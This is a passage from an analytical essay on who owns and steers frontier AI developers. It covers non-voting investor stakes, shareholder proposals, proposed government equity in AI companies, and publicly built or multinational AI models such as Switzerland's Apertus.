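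FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested far more in Anthropic and got less influence. Its $500 million bought shares without votes, and it had no board seat. Bankman-Fried presented himself as making money to give it away, and AI safety was among his causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. The American Bankruptcy Institute put the stake at about 7.8% of Anthropic when the bankruptcy estate was preparing to sell it.

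The estate had to recover money for FTX's creditors, so it sold to whoever would pay. According to The Block, it arranged to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer, the Abu Dhabi company ATIC Third International Investment, took $500 million worth. The trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, agreed to buy $100 million worth. Haqshanas reported in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* that the estate later sold the other 15 million shares for more than $450 million. None of the total, over $1.3 billion, was available for the causes that Bankman-Fried had said he would support.

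Anthropic was fortunate that the shares had no votes. Otherwise, a bankruptcy estate would have held close to 8% of the votes and then sold them to the highest bidders. The same restriction would have denied an honest philanthropist a vote. If a founder can't tell in advance which mission-driven investors will stay solvent, honest and committed, they have good reason to take the investors' money and refuse them votes.

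### Shareholder proposals

Once a company is on the stock market, anyone can buy a share, so voice becomes easier to exercise. US rules have long let small shareholders put proposals to a company's annual meeting. Unlike the binding vote in Broccardo and colleagues' model, the votes on these proposals are usually advisory, so the board does not have to act even if a majority votes in favor.

Shareholders filed many AI proposals in 2024. At Meta and Alphabet, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked for reports on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation, and won about 17% and 18% of the vote. At Amazon, a proposal for a board committee on AI won about 10%. At Microsoft, a conservative campaign group asked for a report on how the company obtained the data it used to train AI, and won about 36% in December. These proposals mostly asked for information or oversight, and none would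 have made a company delay a model.

The totals at Meta and Alphabet understate outside support, because they include the founders' votes. If Mark Zuckerberg cast his 61% against the proposal at Meta, the 17% in favour came from holders of the other 39%, so at least 43% of their votes supported it. Founder control can't explain the results at Amazon and Microsoft, where each share has one vote and most votes were cast against the proposals.

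The big fund managers had a lot to do with that. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard voted for none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals at US companies it held, and BlackRock supported about 4%. They generally said the proposals asked for too much detail or had little bearing on financial value. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has been more willing to vote against company management. In 2023 it asked companies to make their boards responsible for AI and to explain how they manage its risks. In February 2024 it backed a proposal at Apple for a report on the company's use of AI, which failed with 37.5% of the vote. In late 2025 it supported a proposal at Microsoft on human rights risks, which also failed.

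Companies can now more easily leave shareholder proposals off their ballots, because the US securities regulator stopped ruling on most disputes over such exclusions for the 2026 season.

### Why ExxonMobil was different

In 2021 a new investment firm, Engine No. 1, won the best-known victory by a small shareholder with an environmental cause. It owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, a stake worth about $40 million. It argued that the oil company had wasted money and had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil, and shareholders elected three of its four nominees to the twelve-member board.

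Engine No. 1 had almost no votes of its own at Exxon and succeeded by persuading other shareholders. Large public pension funds backed it early, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for some of its candidates. Exxon had lost more than $22 billion the year before, so an investor who cared only about returns could also want new directors. That investor would not have the same reason to replace directors at an AI developer whose value is rising quickly.

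Such a campaign would fail at a founder-controlled company, even with an equally good argument, because the founders could outvote all the other shareholders. Suppose the founders hold *f* percent of the votes and oppose the challenger. To get a majority, the challenger needs more than 50/(100 − *f*) of the remaining votes. At Exxon, which had no controlling founder, *f* was zero and the threshold was 50%. If a founder held 20%, it would be 62.5%, which is difficult but possible. At Meta, where *f* is 61, it is 128%. At SpaceX, where Musk has more than 82% of the votes, it is at least 278%. Because both thresholds exceed 100%, Engine No. 1 would have won no seats at either company even with the support of every other shareholder.

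Winning seats also doesn't guarantee that the company will change. The three new directors were a quarter of Exxon's board. Exxon soon set a target of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but the target excluded the fuel its customers burn, which causes most of the harm. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital, the firm behind the AI proposals at Meta and Alphabet, over a proposal for Exxon to cut emissions faster, which Arjuna then withdrew.

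### Paying for a separate developer

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research helped make modern AI possible, has taken the other course that Berk and van Binsbergen recommend, which is to fund work that profit-seeking investors would not. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. At its launch, he proposed a system that would explain and predict without having aims of its own, whereas commercial developers are mostly building agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Bengio's system could help with scientific research and act as a check on companies' agents by estimating how likely a planned action was to cause harm.

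LawZero began with about $30 million from donors, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Both had earlier paid for a place close to a commercial developer. Governments have since become LawZero's main backers. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have provided CAN$300 million, a little over US$200 million. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more.

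This money does well by Oehmke and Opp's test, because LawZero would hardly exist without it and an ordinary investor wouldn't have funded it instead. Donors also don't need to win votes from a founder, because LawZero had its mission from the start. But LawZero's existence alone doesn't make OpenAI or Google more careful. To affect them, it would have to produce something that they want to use or that a government makes them use, or build a system good enough to take their customers.

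The last of these is unlikely for now because of how much money it would take. Anthropic raised almost $118 billion in November 2026, counting the stock it sold privately to suppliers and partners. That is more than 500 times what Canada and Germany have given LawZero, and even $5 billion would be only about 4% of what Anthropic raised. A tool for checking other companies' agents seems a more realistic goal, since it might need much less computing than a leading general-purpose model.

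### Leaving or staying

LawZero also needs researchers, and the best of them mostly work for the companies Bengio criticises. On October 8, 2026, Bengio asked them to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that shareholders, the profit motive and the race constrain the companies' chief executives, and that safety work there is not slowing the race enough. He argued that some of it conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must get ahead of China, and each American company's belief that only it would use the technology morally.

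Bengio acknowledged that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier and described colleagues as almost resigned to the race. Coxon said they thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of disaster. Those colleagues might describe their position more favourably. If the most worried researchers leave, the company will still train its next model, with fewer people who would notice a danger or object to it. OpenAI's safety committee relies on employees to report problems. Paul Christiano, who is at least as worried as most of them, chose in September to join OpenAI's board.

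Whether staying helps depends on the job. Testing models for dangerous abilities can give a committee grounds to delay a release, as OpenAI's committee has done twice. Making a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce accidents and also make the model easier to sell. Bengio has this sort of work in mind.

Losing staff is likely to hurt a developer more than divestment does. Broccardo and colleagues expect a boycott by workers to act much like one by customers, forcing dirty companies to pay higher wages. How much higher depends on how easily the companies can find replacements, and experienced AI researchers are much scarcer than people willing to buy shares. But researchers who leave one at a time give up their influence without asking for anything in return. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, cited by Oehmke and Opp, found that investors can achieve more by threatening to sell unless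 a company changes than by simply selling. OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to get Altman back in 2023. Safety-minded staff could do the same over a dangerous release if enough of them agreed on what to demand.

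## The case for governments holding shares in AI companies

A government can pass a law that makes an AI company hand over shares, while charities and worried researchers have to persuade the company to give them a say. In 2026 both President Trump and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed that the American public own part of the leading AI companies. OpenAI had already suggested something similar.

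Supporters of these plans have two aims, which are often treated as one in the debate. The first is to share the gains from AI with people who own no stock, which requires only cash-flow rights. The second is to steer the companies, which requires control rights. A fund could do either without the other. Anthropic has raised the idea of a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares for citizens. In the text of the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders quotes the company as wanting such a fund to "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably".

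### The proposals of 2026

In April, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI. The fund would pay its returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares, according to the Free Press Journal. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning that ownership has to spread because, as machines do more of the work, more income goes to their owners and less to workers. Tech Policy Press called the fund's mechanisms vague. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the company's ideas as deliberately early and exploratory.

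On June 5, Trump told reporters that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, making the public their partner. He did not say how large the pieces would be. Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares. Trump's interest seems to have been mainly financial. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) credits him with "a dealmaker's eye for profit", and Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that his administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies.

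In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a more specific version. OpenAI and the other leading US developers would each give 5% of their equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public to own ten times as much, with voting rights. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposed a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in stock. He argues that developers built AI from the writing, art and code of millions of people, who should therefore share in the proceeds. In his office's June statement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he added that the public must be able to slow AI down.

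| Proposal | Would the shares vote? | Who would cast the votes? | Who would receive the income? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not reported | Not reported | Citizens, through direct payments |
| Trump's "partner" idea | Not reported | Not reported | The public, perhaps through a household dividend |
| Altman's 5% from each company | Not reported | Not reported | Citizens, through a fund like Alaska's |
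| Sanders's 50% | Yes | A seven-member federal commission | The public, through payments and services that Congress approves |

In the versions that Trump and Altman discussed, even where the income would go is uncertain. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that it might go to the Treasury, where Congress would decide how to spend it, or to a separate fund whose control would become another political fight.

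By late August, no company had publicly agreed to give the government shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had released no details as of July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) had described the talks as very preliminary, and it is unclear whether they continued into the autumn. Any deal might also need an act of Congress.

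Other developers had not backed the idea. Anthropic was not taking part in the talks in June, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), and Egypt Independent reported in July that it was unclear whether other companies supported the 5% plan. Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50%, Fortune (2026) reported. Roll Call (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

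### What 5% would pay

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company would be worth about $43 billion. Divided among 340 million US residents, that is about $125 each. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4% of its value every year would send each resident about $5 a year.

The payment would be larger if every company joined. Sanders's office estimates that a 50% stake in the companies covered by his bill, which include some chipmakers and data-centre owners, would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% stake would therefore be worth $700 billion and would pay about $82 a person each year. Sanders's own plan, with a 50% stake and a 5% payout, would pay just over $1,000. Alaska's fund paid each resident about that much in 2025 and $3,284 in 2022.

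Shares in a growing company may pay no dividends for years. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Fortune. A fund that held only OpenAI shares would have to sell some to pay anyone, and its stake would shrink. Under Sanders's bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. If the commission chose not to sell any, it would need about $350 billion a year in dividends, mostly from companies that prefer to spend their cash on computing.

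Taxes already give the government a larger claim on profits than Altman proposed. Of each $100 of taxable profit, federal corporate tax takes $21, and a 5% owner's share of the remaining $79 is about $4. Shares have an advantage when a company reinvests everything, because it may pay little tax for a decade while its value multiplies, and a shareholder gains from that growth immediately.

### How much a stake would steer

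A government could not steer an AI company with a 5% stake that carried no votes, and ordinary voting rights would make almost no difference. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, regardless of who owns the rest of the company. At Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, the founders could outvote the government on any board seat that ordinary shareholders fill.

Sanders's bill would get around this by covering every class of stock. The American Action Forum points out that a company could not pay the tax with existing shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the government, split among the classes in the same proportions as the existing shares. Elon Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX would fall from 82% to 41%, and the government would have 50%. Even if every other shareholder voted with him, Musk could only tie with the government.

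The same rule could weaken the bodies meant to protect the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic. Read literally, it would give the commission a second Class T share at Anthropic, with as many votes as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's, so the trust could no longer elect four directors on its own. OpenAI's Foundation would have to share its Class N stock in the same way.

The commission would fill as many board seats as its votes allowed. The bill requires it to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these aims against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. This frees the directors from pressure to maximise returns, but it is open to Michael Jensen's objection that a manager with several goals can justify almost any decision.

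Half-ownership would also make it much more expensive to raise money. The bill would require a company to match every later share issue with an equal number of free shares for the government. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, owned half by the government and half by private investors, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion. The government's half is worth $55 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Google and Meta could not use their advertising profits to fund their AI businesses instead, because the bill would also make them split off those businesses within 90 days.

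The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The drafters call the transfer a tax, but a court might consider it a taking of property without compensation.

### Alaska, Norway, Intel and US Steel

Governments have held corporate shares in several ways, with very different amounts of control. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue in a broad range of assets. Alaska controls oil drilling through leases and laws, not through the fund. Altman's plan resembles this arrangement only loosely, partly because an AI fund built from donated shares would be less diversified and would depend on the few companies whose success it was meant to share. OpenAI's April version, which would also buy into companies that use AI, is closer to Alaska's fund.

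Norway's much larger oil fund gives the state somewhat more say. The fund votes at company meetings, as it did on the AI proposals at Apple and Microsoft. It can also exclude companies, such as makers of tobacco or nuclear weapons, on ethical grounds. An ethics council recommends exclusions and the central bank decides. Exclusion means not holding a company's shares, so it keeps Norway's money out of the company more reliably than it changes what the company does. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, partly because it feared that the fund might have to sell its highly valuable shares in the biggest American technology companies.

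The US Commerce Department converted $8.9 billion in grants into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gives it little formal control. PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that Intel's shares had risen fourfold, so the investment has done very well financially.

At US Steel, by contrast, the government has veto rights but no claim on profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the government made its approval conditional on a golden share, a single share that carries those rights. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, notes that it allows the government to veto plant closures and certain other decisions. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after officials reportedly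 threatened to use the veto.

Of these designs, the golden share would be the most useful for steering an AI developer. It could let the government block the release of a model that failed a specified test, the transfer of its weights abroad or the sale of the company. It would cost taxpayers nothing, and a founder with majority control could not override it. It would also give the government, by contract, roughly the power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June on a doubtful legal basis.

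But a veto cannot make a company do more safety research or train a model differently. A president who held one without published criteria could also use it to retaliate against political opponents. The government obtained its golden share because Nippon needed permission for a merger. To get one in an AI company, it would need something comparable to offer, or a new law. Deutscher found it unclear whether officials wanted such an arrangement with AI developers.

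### Owning and regulating at the same time

The main objection to all these plans is that a government that profits from a company may regulate it less. Axios raised this objection to OpenAI's offer, noting that a stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

At 5%, that interest is small. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by 2%, or $17 billion, the government would lose about $850 million on paper, roughly 0.01% of what it spends in a year. Taxes on OpenAI's future profits already give it a bigger reason to want the company to succeed. Under Sanders's bill the interest would be far larger, and voters would share it. A safety law that cut the value of AI companies by a fifth would reduce the annual payment by about $200 a person, or $800 for a family of four. Even if the commission accepted that loss for the sake of public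 safety, Congress might not.

Politicians can also care about a share price for reasons unrelated to the budget. Axios reported that Trump, pointing to the Intel deal, said he "should be a stockbroker". A president who treats a rising stock as a personal success has a reason to avoid rules that would lower its price, even if the government owns few shares.

AI companies may see a government stake as protection. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that giving up a little equity could cost a developer less than strict regulation or a forced break-up, and calls a small public stake potential "political insurance". Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, also suspects that the labs want insurance against regulation, as well as against Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A speaker in the Council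 on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might want government contracts or Trump's friendship. OpenAI first approached the White House more than a year before its 5% offer became public, so the idea cannot have been prompted by the government's delay of GPT-5.6, which came only days before the news.

Other critics fear too much government control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that state ownership would merge corporate and government power and could lead to mass surveillance, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美国版“AI全民红利”？*. Non-voting shares are a good answer to this fear because they give officials no new way to direct the company, but they don't address the worry about lax regulation. The government would still have an interest in the company's profits, without votes it could use to make the company more careful.

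Kalash proposes separating the owner from the regulator. An independent fund would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in running the fund. Companies would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law in return for their shares. This would stop a regulator from worrying about its own portfolio. It would help less with a president or a Congress that wanted credit for the dividend, because they appoint the regulators and write the laws.

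Independence is also hard to guarantee. Under Sanders's bill, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But the president would choose all seven from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. A party that held the White House and both chambers could pick the whole commission, as long as at least three of its choices were not party members. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, but that clause would not stop Congress from using other money.

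Equal stakes in every company would give the government less reason to favour one over another, for example by delaying a competitor's model. Voluntary donations of shares would not achieve this if some developers refused, and a developer that had given 5% might expect better treatment than one that had given nothing. Even with equal stakes, the government would gain from lighter rules for the whole industry and from keeping out new companies in which it had no shares.

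An owner of half of every leading developer could, in principle, slow them all down at once, which no single company's board can do. Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI, but his bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. That rule protects customers from a government-run cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from getting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models together, in which case each board would still have to worry that the others would go ahead.

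## The case for models built by public bodies, alone or together

A government that holds shares in an AI company still has to work through the company's directors. It could instead fund its own model and decide from the start how to train it and who may use it. Supporters call this public AI, meaning models or computing that are publicly funded, accountable to the public and available to everyone.

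Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, made an early case for publicly built models in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, published in June 2023. They pointed out that training a leading model then cost more than $100 million, which a government could afford without owning chip factories or data centres. A congressional task force had recently recommended spending $2.6 billion on computing and data for researchers, but Schneier and Sanders thought this would mostly benefit the big technology companies. They also rejected licensing a private model, because the government would learn little about how the company had trained it and would have no control over how it worked.

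### What a public developer could do differently

A company has to earn a return on what it spends on training. That gives it reasons to sell advertising, use other people's writing without paying, keep its methods secret, and build systems that employers will buy because they cost less than staff. A tax-funded developer does not need to earn that return. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that such a developer refuse advertising money, train only on properly licensed data and make its models open. It would aim to make AI as useful as possible to society, not to replace people with AGI.

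The promise about advertising is the easiest to keep and check. Someone who asks an assistant which pension to choose would know that no pension company had paid for the answer. The promise about replacing people is much harder to build into a model. A system that helps a nurse write up notes can also let a hospital dismiss its typists, and the hospital decides whether to do so. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to use gives up most of its remaining influence over such decisions.

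The Public AI Network (2024), a group that promotes public AI, argues that regulation cannot achieve the same results. Rules may let a society slow or stop AI development but not direct it, and a company that dislikes them can withdraw from the market, as Meta did when it withheld a model from the European Union. The group sets three conditions for public AI: everyone can use it free or at cost, the public has ultimate control over its development, and its funding lasts long enough for others to build on it safely. Schneier and Sanders (2023) raised a similar concern about nonprofits, doubting that their intentions would survive market pressure and changes of leadership, and gave OpenAI as their example.

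### A public option or a takeover

Most supporters would leave private companies in business. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on Schneier's website, compares a public model to the postal service. Everyone could use the model, and private companies would have to match its price, quality and ethical standards or offer something better. If a public assistant cost $5 a month and had no advertisements, a private one that charged $20 and showed them would have to be much better to keep its customers. But if the public assistant worked poorly, few people would switch to it and the companies could ignore it.

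Schneier and Sanders's proposal of August 2026 goes much further. They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic might never make lasting profits, because a frontier model is expensive to train, becomes outdated within months, and competes with free Chinese and open models. They proposed that if investors came to agree and the companies collapsed, the United States should turn them into government agencies.

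They would split each company in two. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The data centres would become utilities, like water and electricity suppliers, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) explains that a regulator usually lets such a utility earn a fixed rate of return on its pipes, wires and other assets. AI assets lose their value much faster than pipes do, so the paper suggests letting an AI utility recover its costs over two or three years. A water company that recovers the cost of a $9 billion reservoir over 45 years charges its customers $200 million a year before any return. An AI utility that recovered the same sum over three years would have to charge $3 billion a year.

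So far, investors have not rejected either company. Anthropic completed its share sale three months after the article appeared, and a government that took it over now would owe its shareholders about $1.5 trillion. The plan would cost far less after a crash. OpenAI's projected 2026 loss of $14 billion is about 7% of the research spending that Congress oversees.

Even after a crash, the argument would have a weakness, because if free models really are almost as good, the government could use one of those and let the companies fail. Schneier and Sanders reply, in effect, that the companies' value lies in their scientists and engineers. Yet they would also cut pay to civil-service levels and let anyone who objected leave, and the events of November 2023 showed how little OpenAI would be worth without its staff. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories and can pay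 more than civil-service rates, so a similar arrangement might avoid this problem.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in building a public model. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open".

EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* lists the model's funders. CSCS gave more than 10 million GPU-hours (each an hour's use of one AI chip) on its Alps supercomputer, for Apertus and for related models in particular fields. The board that oversees the federal universities also paid, and Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, contributed. EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the federal universities' funding for the wider programme at 20 million Swiss francs.

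This was very little money by the industry's standards. Tan and colleagues price 100,000 GPU-hours at about $150,000, so 10 million would be worth about $15 million. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $480 million for training xAI's Grok 4, about 30 times as much.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two models, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 70 billion. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, using up to 4,096 GPUs at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token, which for the larger model gives

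6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Training Apertus took fewer, so the strictest rules would not normally apply to it.

The Swiss team was unusually careful about data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to collect their pages. The team applied the requests in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web, so if a newspaper opted out in 2024, they also dropped articles that others had copied from it in 2019. They filtered out personal details and toxic text. They also changed the training method so that the model skips some words in each passage when it learns to predict the next one, which makes it hard for the model to reproduce a text from memory. This worked even on passages the model had seen 128 times.

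Apertus still falls short of the standard Schneier and Sanders set. They want a public developer to use licensed data, but much of Apertus's training text came from web pages whose owners had not objected.

About 40% of the training text was not in English. The text covered 1,811 languages, including Romansh, a Swiss national language that only tens of thousands of people speak.

At its release, Apertus was one of the strongest models whose developers had published everything, including the training data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported that, on multilingual tests, it also beat some models with open weights but undisclosed training data. *Apertus tested*, a review by the German technology publisher Heise, noted from the Apertus team's own figures that it could not match the best commercial models. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*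 that a few early users called it "unusable" within weeks of its release.

A year later, downloads had passed four million. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one organisation may download a model many times, or download it once and serve thousands of people. CSCS (2026) gives more informative examples. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament debates for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements.

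The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It handles images and audio and follows instructions better than the first version, but Ibrahim found that weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard to compete. Liip, a Swiss software company, tested it on a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. The public version of that chatbot runs on the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

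In September, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real use, a year after the original release. Companies that run their own chatbots get such feedback from the first day, so a laboratory that gives its model away and leaves the service to others has a serious handicap. But Imanol Schlag, one of the Swiss team's leaders, said in July that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

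### Which choices came from public money

The support for Romansh is the clearest effect of public funding. Romansh speakers could never repay the cost as customers, but they are citizens of the country that paid for the model. Publishing the data and code also suits a funder that wants no financial return, but that funder need not be a state. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, does the same with its Olmo models. The team also honoured old opt-outs and so gave up text that competitors could use, but European law was already pushing developers that way.

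Apertus's lack of advertising proves little, because its developers don't run a consumer service on which anyone could advertise. A better test is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. It comes from Current AI, an international partnership founded at a Paris summit in 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep talking, and it shows them how much time they have spent. A company that depends on its users' attention would have less reason to build those features. Current AI aims to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, about 2% of what Anthropic raised in November 2026 alone.

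Spain also has a public model, Salamandra, and Singapore has SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asian languages. Tan and colleagues, who support public AI, wrote in August 2025 that the publicly funded models of this kind were not in use. Apertus has since found some users, but Tan and colleagues' main complaint was that each country was repeating the others' work with too little money.

### Why several states might build together

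The cost of training a model doesn't rise with the number of users, though the cost of answering their questions does. Ten countries that share one model can therefore split a training bill that each would otherwise pay in full. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Yoshua Bengio, base their blueprint on this, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. It is meant for what they call bridge powers, countries with plenty of AI talent and some computing power, but not enough computing power to reach the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

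Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country that relies on foreign AI can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign users did in June 2026. Open models offer some protection, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country already has. But Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to stop the release of the most capable open models, which would leave countries that rely on open models increasingly far behind.

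They are less convincing on talent. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, and suggest that a joint project could bring many of them home. But the 87 include people who left long ago and have well-paid jobs in California, and the count doesn't show how many would return.

### Four designs

The Oxford blueprint is the least specific of the designs. Countries would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might get access in proportion to what they gave. Abecassis and colleagues want managers who can act quickly under the supervision of member states, but they leave the voting rules to the founding members. The founders would also choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

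Tan and colleagues base their proposal on Airbus. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, created the aircraft maker because their separate firms were too small to compete with Boeing. Under the plan, each country would nominate a company or public laboratory, such as Mistral in France or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain. Together they would do the expensive first stage of training. Each would then adapt the shared model to its own country's language and laws, and would own the result. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with four laboratories, because twenty would be too hard to coordinate, and agreeing in advance on how to shut the project down if it failed.

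Airbus's first customers were a few airlines, many of them close to governments, so states could help guarantee sales. An AI company would lack that advantage. CERRE's *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, stresses that consumer and business markets are much harder to influence. It also finds that governments must believe they will get a fair share of the benefits. That conflicts with Tan and colleagues' wish to avoid permanent national quotas, which can force a project to give work to a country that does it badly.

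CERN, the physics laboratory, has a simpler arrangement. States pay in proportion to national income, each has one vote, and the laboratory publishes its results. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European project of the same name to build frontier models and support start-ups. CERN's rules are generous to small states, perhaps because discoveries in particle physics rarely have immediate commercial or military value. The largest contributors to a frontier AI project would probably want more votes, and members might refuse to publish a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

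*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the US and its allies set up Intelsat, a satellite organisation, in 1964. Votes were allocated by each country's use of international telephone lines. The US started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the US also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, so Europe could delay them but not block them.

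Intelsat also handled the problem of fair returns sensibly, by awarding members contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. In 1973 a new agreement capped the US vote at 40%. Competition from other satellites and undersea cables later weakened the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to AI. The nine founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own, and sell the remaining 23% to other states and companies, though only states could vote. Members would ban frontier training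 outside the project.

With 52% of the votes, the US could take most decisions alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic aims would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the shares that could vote, the US would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the need for six founders to agree could stop it from making these decisions by itself.

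| Design | Members | Money | Votes | Ownership | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford blueprint | Bridge powers; no fixed list | Cash, computing, data or staff | Founders would decide | Founders would decide | Guaranteed for members |
| Airbus for AI | Mid-sized powers, starting with about four laboratories | State investment, purchase commitments, public computing | No rule proposed | Each national company owns its finished model | One shared service for customers |
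| CERN's rules | Mostly European states | In proportion to national income | One per state | CERN owns its machines | Anyone can read the results |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | The US, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia and later others | Members' capital and charges for use | By use; the US always above half | Intelsat owned the satellites, and members could own ground stations | Satellite service and free use of inventions for members |
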